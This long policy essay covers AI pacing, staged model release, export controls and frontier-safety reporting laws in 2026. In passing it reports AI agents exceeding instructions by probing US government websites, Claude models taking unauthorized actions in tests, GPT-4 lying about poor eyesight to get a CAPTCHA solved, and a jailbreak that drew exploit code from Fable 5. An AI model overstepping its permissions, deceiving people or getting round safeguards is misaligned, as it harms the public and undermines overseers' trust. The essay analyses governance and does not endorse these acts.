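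A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. In November it said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026).

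It's hard to say how large that cost was. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run, because it may be able to use some of the chips to serve customers.

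The government's role is also hard to judge. Condon describes pressure from lawmakers to slow down, but President Trump said around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". It is therefore very unlikely that OpenAI paused because it expected an immediate federal crackdown. It may have been more worried about what a future Congress would do.

Anthropic's models also took unauthorized actions during tests, and it too paused some training. According to Fortune (2026), the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. The reassignments are more convincing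 than a statement of concern because they took engineers away from building products to sell.

By then the companies were also trying to coordinate. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals, although Siddiqui thought agreement might be difficult to reach. When Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Altman supported it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman acknowledged that the shift toward safety would have a downside but thought it worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

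One promise did spread quickly. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman called this "a great idea, and we will do the same", as White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's proposal, though Hassabis said some parts needed more work. This looks like the Race to the Top, but admitting evaluators requires companies to give up much less than stopping work would, so they can match the promise with little fear of falling behind. Around the same time, Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

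The same article shows a limit to coordination among American companies. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry accused US organizations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. If American developers restrain themselves and Chinese ones don't, the restraint shortens the American lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused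 For Six Weeks*). That stated reason distinguishes the delay from OpenAI's pauses.

Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that block misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. It had also let in outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Yicai adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

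Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up about half of it. That is a large commercial risk to take voluntarily, and it counts against the view that developers drop their promises as soon as competition gets fierce.

The effect on safety may be much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median resulting delay in dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company will probably start its pretraining run in January with better methods than it had in November. The estimate depends on many uncertain inputs, but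 it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the delay to approach a month.

Both assessments can be true, because a delay can be expensive for Anthropic and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. The expense matters most for judging whether companies keep costly promises, but the two or three days matter more for deciding whether voluntary restraint can replace law. The delay could also be worth more than the forecast suggests if Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, since that would reduce the danger from the model whenever it arrives.

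Lifland is more impressed by Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimates that if the company kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate us from an extremely dangerous system, and points out that even then the waits would total only 84 days.

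Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was real. On StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked how anyone could tell it apart from an ordinary gap between training runs, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and need its computers for the later stages anyway. Jacob Young replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower. That is reasonable, but it relies on employees who know the training schedule and are willing to risk their jobs. The embedded evaluators would be better placed to check, if Anthropic lets them see the schedule and publish what they find.

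The delay may not have fulfilled a promise, since Anthropic's current policy apparently didn't require it and Amodei presents it as voluntary. A company deserves some credit for doing more than it promised, but the delay is little evidence of whether Anthropic would honor a commitment it had come to regret. The delay began in November, so the decision may have come before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and the two could easily be unrelated.

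On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with the limits changing as safety methods improved. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Both also want help from governments, so the two companies with the most experience of voluntary pauses evidently don't want to depend on them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by developers together with government measures that "shift incentives" and make monitoring easier. In the repeated game, shifting incentives corresponds to the fine, and easier monitoring to the higher chance of detection.

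### A test that would settle more

None of these episodes meets all the conditions for a convincing test. A developer would first have to make a specific promise, such as not to train a more capable model until its security met a published standard. That promise would have to start constraining the developer while a rival was visibly pulling ahead, with better models and growing sales. The developer would then have to keep the promise for months and let outsiders confirm that it had, with no law or imminent threat of one to explain its behavior. The last condition may be the hardest to establish, because Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is sometimes forced to act by pressures that outsiders can't easily see.

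OpenAI's handling of Astra meets part of this standard. The threshold existed beforehand, and Anthropic had taken the lead in publicly available models in June. But the slowdown was short and followed a scandal. Anthropic's delay did not follow a scandal, but it also did not fulfill an earlier promise, and the company was one of the leaders when the delay began.

January offers a better test, because Amodei has said that Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". If OpenAI or Google releases a clearly stronger model over the winter and Anthropic still extends the delay, that would be good evidence that a company can hold back under pressure. If pretraining starts on schedule, outsiders will learn very little unless Anthropic publishes the standard it was aiming for and its embedded evaluators confirm that it met that standard.

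If a company weakened a promise shortly before it would have had to keep it, that would be evidence in the other direction. Critics suspect that Anthropic did this in February 2026. To show it, they would need to know how close the company's unreleased models were to a threshold at the time, and whether its safeguards were ready. An evaluator with an employee's access could check both the next time a developer rewrites its framework. SB 53 already requires the developer to publish its reasons, which the evaluator could compare with the test results.

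## Who decides when a model is released in stages

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 were mostly about when to train a model. Developers also have to decide who can use a finished model, and in what order. OpenAI made that decision on its own in 2019. By June 2026, US officials were making part of the decision, although their legal authority was doubtful in one case and they had none in another.

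### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text from almost any opening. Researchers usually published their models along with their results, but OpenAI released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. It also called the decision an experiment and hoped other laboratories would start discussing when to publish. Over the next nine months, it released larger versions.

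| Date in 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had released (number of weights) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of abuse and worked with universities studying how convincing the text was. Its report that November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found no strong evidence of misuse. The last stage held back very little, because text from the full model was only slightly more convincing than text from the version already public. Readers in a Cornell University survey gave them average credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, respectively.

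People outside OpenAI were also trying to reproduce the model. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking with people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own full-size version, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to train. They reasoned that if two people could do this, so could anyone with bad intentions and a modest budget.

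Many researchers thought OpenAI was breaking a good norm. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at the California Institute of Technology who also worked at Nvidia, accused it of hype and argued that secrecy would hurt academics more than well-funded wrongdoers. Hugh Zhang's essay *Dear OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. People learned to distrust altered photographs because they knew how easy it was to make them, and Zhang thought the same would happen with text.

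In this episode, critics punished OpenAI for withholding a model, mostly by ridiculing it and accusing it of seeking publicity, but nobody seems to have punished Gokaslan and Cohen for publishing one. Judging by who was punished, openness was the norm in 2019 and staged release was a proposal to change it. Leahy's change of mind is the best evidence that the proposal had some influence.

### Launches and downloads

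With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI largely replaced delayed release with continuing control over access, which made better commercial sense. From June 2020 customers could use the model only by sending requests to OpenAI's computers, so the company kept the weights and could watch for misuse, cut people off and charge them. New customers had to join a waiting list until OpenAI dropped it in November 2021.

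Competition then shortened the delays that remained. OpenAI opened its image generator DALL-E 2 to a limited group in April 2022. In August the startup Stability AI released the weights of a rival, Stable Diffusion, and about five weeks later OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2. In November OpenAI made ChatGPT available to anyone who wanted an account. Google, which had been cautious about releasing its chatbots, released one within four months.

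Meta tried a version of staged release in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week. That July, Meta let nearly anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it commercially. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Meta's later case for open models rested on commercial reasons as much as safety, since businesses want to customize models, keep sensitive data in-house and avoid depending on one supplier.

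Some caution remained. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in March 2023. But a developer that released a model to everyone at once could expect praise and customers, with little sign that its peers would penalize it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Staged release returned on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The reason was the model's skill at hacking. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model in the evening for a way into a system and have a working attack by morning.

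Anthropic instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a program meant to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Access went to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model for defensive work such as scanning their own code and testing their own systems for ways in. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

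Anthropic, a private company, decided who could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves first. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that schools, hospitals and utilities without much money were among the organizations left out, and that European governments objected to an American company making decisions that affected their national security. At least one group also got around the restrictions, gaining unauthorized access to the model through an Anthropic vendor.

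Anthropic briefed US officials before the launch, although no law required it to. Soon afterwards, the administration resisted Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organizations, which was the first reported sign that officials wanted a say in the membership.

OpenAI ran a similar program called Trusted Access for Cyber. It released GPT-5.5-Cyber to a restricted group about a month after the Mythos announcement. The Machine Herald (2026) describes three tiers: a public model with standard restrictions, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber at the top. According to TechCrunch, Sam Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" days before the release.

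The two companies' shared circumstances would be enough to explain why they did the same thing within weeks of each other, even without a norm. Both had models that were becoming dangerous in the same way, and both could be blamed for an attack that used one. OpenAI wasn't simply copying Anthropic, because it had introduced Trusted Access in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Altman's remark is also evidence against a norm, since he was mocking a competitor for its restraint.

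If a third developer had released an equally capable model to everyone in May, it would have been a better test of whether researchers, customers or recruits objected, but no developer did this. The closest case came in June, when Anthropic itself widened access and the government imposed the penalty.

### The order of June 2

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on May 21 but called off the signing because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners, while some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The order he signed on June 2 set the limit at 30 days.

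Under the order, those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, rather than directly before public release. The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get the model before everyone else. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

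The process applies to "covered frontier models", a category based on a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in form but stresses how much administrative structure the government was building around it.

The order gave officials no new power over developers. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework, and the order set up no appeal process. A developer that thought the agency had wrongly classified its model could decline to take part. A hospital or software company that officials left off the list of partners had no such option, and the order gave it no rights to enforce in court.

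### The letter about Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on June 9, a week after the order and well before the framework existed. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general release.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

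The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive abilities. The company tested older and weaker models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model anyone can download, and all of them could produce the same exploit code.

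Commerce was using export controls, which restrict the goods and technical information that companies can send abroad. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country. The department can send a single company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

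Whether the law allowed this depends largely on whether using a model counts as receiving it. A person who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that calling this a release of technology would be a considerable stretch. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

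Commerce can reasonably reply that foreign companies can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train their own, a process called distillation, so access might eventually give away much of what the controls are meant to protect. The law review article answers that the rules already deal with something similar in ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export.

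Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to Commerce and finds its authority at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But this would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop those answers, which was disputed. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law covered it.

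Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, where it would have had limited grounds for a challenge. The export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so a company mainly has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so no court decided whether access counts as an export.

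On June 26 Commerce sent a letter allowing Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter didn't mention lifting the restrictions on Fable 5. Officials had largely recreated Glasswing, except that the government now approved the members. This arrangement lasted until June 30, when Commerce lifted the remaining controls.

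By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a share of its computing power. These promises are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them after the government had shown it could take the company's best product off the market overnight.

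### GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

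OpenAI launched the model on June 26 to about 20 companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that the government had requested a limited preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Needing government approval for each customer is close to needing a license, which goes beyond the courtesy of sharing a customer list.

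OpenAI said it was phasing the release partly because tests can't capture every way people might use a model, even though it judged that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected it might need to stagger the launch but hadn't expected limits this tight. OpenAI probably would have staged the release without the government's request, which mainly changed how many customers got access and who chose them.

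No statute or order clearly gave those offices the power to require this, and they didn't claim to be requiring it. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and objected to the process becoming "the long-term default". It might reasonably have seen refusal as risky, having just watched Commerce shut down its main rival's models, though Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic letter. Because the arrangement was only a request, there was no formal decision to appeal. A business denied access to GPT-5.6 couldn't easily find out whether OpenAI or an official had turned it down.

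*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave July 9 as the date for the wide release, 13 days after the limited one.

The framework that was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements is hard to assess because the administration kept it private. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. As of September 10 the White House still hadn't published it, CBS News reported. Its only known legal basis was the June order, so it should have been voluntary too. Companies at the meeting may have learned what it required, but their customers, smaller developers and the public had no way to tell whether officials were following it, or to appeal if they weren't.

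### Who is delayed

Staging a release is only worthwhile if it delays the right people, whoever makes the decision. Commey's paper models this with three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model, for example by stealing it, distilling it or using a foreign one. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain a piece of software, can do the same but usually have fewer options. Opportunistic attackers mostly wait until a model is easy to obtain.

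In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for a withheld capability at rate a and defenders at rate b, so their average waits are 1/a and 1/b years. In the illustrative baseline, a is 0.95 and b is 0.70, so the waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With future time discounted at rate r, the total discounted time with the capability is a/(r(a + r)) for attackers and b/(r(b + r)) for defenders. When r is 0.35, these are 2.09 and 1.90 years. Withholding gives attackers the advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do (a > b).

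That condition doesn't settle whether to release a model. Release would also help the opportunists, who might otherwise never get access to the model, and a developer can't recall weights that people have copied. Commey therefore compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving selected defenders a head start before releasing the weights, releasing the weights at once with safeguards, and releasing them with minimal restrictions.

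Each policy came out best under some assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of cases, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose. Continued control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes.

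The most useful result for Glasswing concerns the head start. It works only if defenders put the model to use before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If m is the rate at which the selected defenders do so and w is the length of the head start in years, the chance of success is

m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)w))

| Head start | Commey's baseline (m = 2.5, a = 0.95) | Slow defenders, fast attackers (m = 0.5, a = 4) |
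|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 8% | 2% |
| 30 days | 18% | 3% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |

The 13-day and 30-day rows suggest that a few weeks give defenders little protection unless they are much faster than the baseline, which assumes an average wait of nearly five months. Companies like those in Glasswing may well be faster. The government's 30 days under the June order come before the partners get the model, so officials can test it during that period, but private defenders get no benefit. OpenAI also used the GPT-5.6 preview to test its safeguards, a benefit the formula doesn't count.

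The lag between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough limit on how long withholding a model can help. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) measures that lag against the best closed models. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that, on broader benchmarks, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. If the cybersecurity gap also applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by around October or November, whatever Anthropic decided in April.

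However, the lag doesn't show whether withholding a model helps attackers or defenders more. Commey assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but a new open-weight model becomes available to both on the same day. The two groups then differ in how quickly they can use it. Benchmark scores can also understate how much two models differ in their ability to carry out a difficult attack.

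Under Commey's model, the June letter looks harder to justify if Anthropic's tests were right. When attackers already have an adequate substitute, withholding a model no longer delays them, but it can still deprive defenders of a useful tool. Kimi K2.7 was already available for the tasks in the Amazon report. Commerce could answer that it was worried about what a better jailbreak of Fable 5 might reveal. That concern is reasonable because Fable 5 shared its underlying abilities with Mythos 5, but Commerce didn't publish a case for it.

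### A norm that hardened, or officials choosing case by case

In 2026, the government may have turned a young norm into something firmer. Anthropic and OpenAI were already giving their most dangerous models to trusted defenders first, and the June order used the same idea. Anthropic had worked with officials as they developed the approach behind the order. The restrictions on the two companies came within two weeks of each other and concerned models with similar abilities, so officials may have been applying a consistent threshold that they hadn't yet written down.

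The other reading, that officials bypassed both the norm and the law, fits the events of June better. If the government had been enforcing the norm, a developer that followed it should have been fairly safe. Anthropic had followed it by giving the less restricted version to selected defenders and putting strong safeguards on the public one, and it still received the letter. Officials had no published standard to apply. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as vindication, which made it harder to believe that the jailbreak was the only reason for it.

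There also wasn't much of a norm to turn into a formal rule. Two companies had restricted access for a few months, and their peers hadn't penalized any developer for doing otherwise. The clearer norm may be a reactive one, in Helmke and Levitsky's terms, that started after the letter. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks, based on how much extra capability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. If developers and officials both adopt it, they could at least begin their next argument about a jailbreak with an agreed measure.

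Publishing the framework would help decide between the readings, especially if it explained how officials choose trusted partners and what a developer can do when it disagrees. It would then matter whether officials applied the same threshold to a company on good terms with the White House. It would be even more informative if a developer declined the voluntary review and released a powerful model to everyone. The process would be as voluntary as the order describes if the developer heard nothing from Commerce, but the review would be a license requirement in practice if the developer soon received an export control letter.

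The norm of staged release needs a separate test, in a case where the government does not intervene. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November shows that a developer can still restrict access without a public order, but not that other developers expect it to. Evidence of that expectation would require another developer to release a comparable model without staging and lose recruits, customers or the cooperation of outside testers as a result.

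## Whether a legal duty makes safety reports more candid

Only a few selected partners try a model before its release. Everyone else learns about its risks mostly from the safety report, which California has required with each new frontier model since January 2026.

A law can fairly easily increase the number of safety reports, but making them candid is harder. A candid report includes facts the developer would rather not share, such as that a safeguard failed or that a test was too easy to prove much. A developer can publish a report on time, with a heading for each topic in the statute, and still leave these facts out.

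### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every trained model come with a short document explaining its purpose, how its makers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates by age and gender, because a single accuracy figure could hide that the program made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

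A page or two was enough to describe a model with a single use. General-purpose models have far more uses, and their risks also depend on the filters and other software around them. OpenAI published a longer "system card" with its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and another with GPT-4 in March 2023.

The GPT-4 system card was candid about some embarrassing behavior, including a test in which the model persuaded a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But the accompanying technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training methods, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI had published much of this information for GPT-3.

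Researchers criticized OpenAI and joked about the "open" in its name, but customers didn't seem to mind. Two months later, Google withheld the size of its new model, PaLM 2. Criticism was evidently too weak to protect the old norm of disclosing methods. Under the narrower norm that replaced it, developers could keep their methods secret, but their peers still expected them to describe the risks.

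Secrecy about methods can spread to findings about risk. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Their sources said the company had stopped one paper because it made Google's Gemini look worse than GPT-4. Google DeepMind still published a lot of research, and a company has obvious reasons not to give its best ideas to competitors. But researchers who can't publish have trouble finding their next job, so the policy hurts them first, and the company could then lose staff.

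### Three launches in 2025

Even the narrower norm came under strain in 2025, when three leading developers launched major models without a safety report.

| Model | Launch | Safety report | Public reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | A short model card on April 16 | Criticism from policy researchers, then an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians in August |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No separate system card | Criticism from safety researchers |
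| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | Model card on August 20 | Criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic |

Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro was still experimental, although anyone could use it. The parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. In May, OpenAI opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1, and promised to update it regularly.

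The Grok 4 case looks most like peers enforcing a norm. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working at OpenAI, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly condemned xAI for launching the model without a safety report. Barak acknowledged that criticizing a competitor was awkward but thought the issue mattered more. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch.

The criticism may have worked, but xAI finished its overdue safety framework in the same month, so it could have been catching up on late documents anyway. In all three cases the penalty was bad publicity, which seems to have been enough to get the company to publish a document eventually, but only after people had been using the model for weeks.

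### What California requires

SB 53 explicitly responds to this unevenness. In the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

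A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, such as setting danger thresholds, using outside assessors and managing risks from models it uses internally. It must also describe how the developer incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so once a norm spreads among developers, each of them may have to address it in writing.

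A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The basic report need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders were involved and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card counts as a report if it contains this information. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

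Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. None of these documents is available under the state's public records law.

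Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exception should give honest researchers some protection if a risk estimate turns out to be wrong. That matters given the worry that legal penalties make companies' lawyers cut anything awkward.

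### The other laws

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents since August 2, 2025. From August 2, 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

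Under the code, a developer sends its full framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and publishes summaries only where they are needed to deal with the risks. According to a California Senate press release on SB 53, this is the main difference from California, where the safety documents are public. A developer might tell a regulator more in private than it would tell its customers, so reports under the European system could be more candid, though fewer people would see them.

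New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and most of the changes brought it closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90%, leaving a cap of $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

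| Law | When the main duties begin | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 1, 2027 for disclosures to the state; January 1, 2028 for frameworks and audits | An independent auditor checks compliance every year |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the state's power to write rules. This could be the most important difference, because New York could require more informative reports without passing another law. Large developers in New York will also have to follow the frameworks they publish, according to Davis Polk.

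Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois audit as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. It is also the last requirement to take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audits begin in 2028 and argues that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, since developers will offer their best models in all of them. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, so that standard might not last until the audits begin.

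### A standard that the developer writes

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and colleagues, whose Carnegie report explains how to implement it, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may fix bad rules in place if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, the evidence that developers disclose and the government checks is meant to inform later laws.

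AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If California had prescribed specific tests in 2025, some would probably be useless by now.

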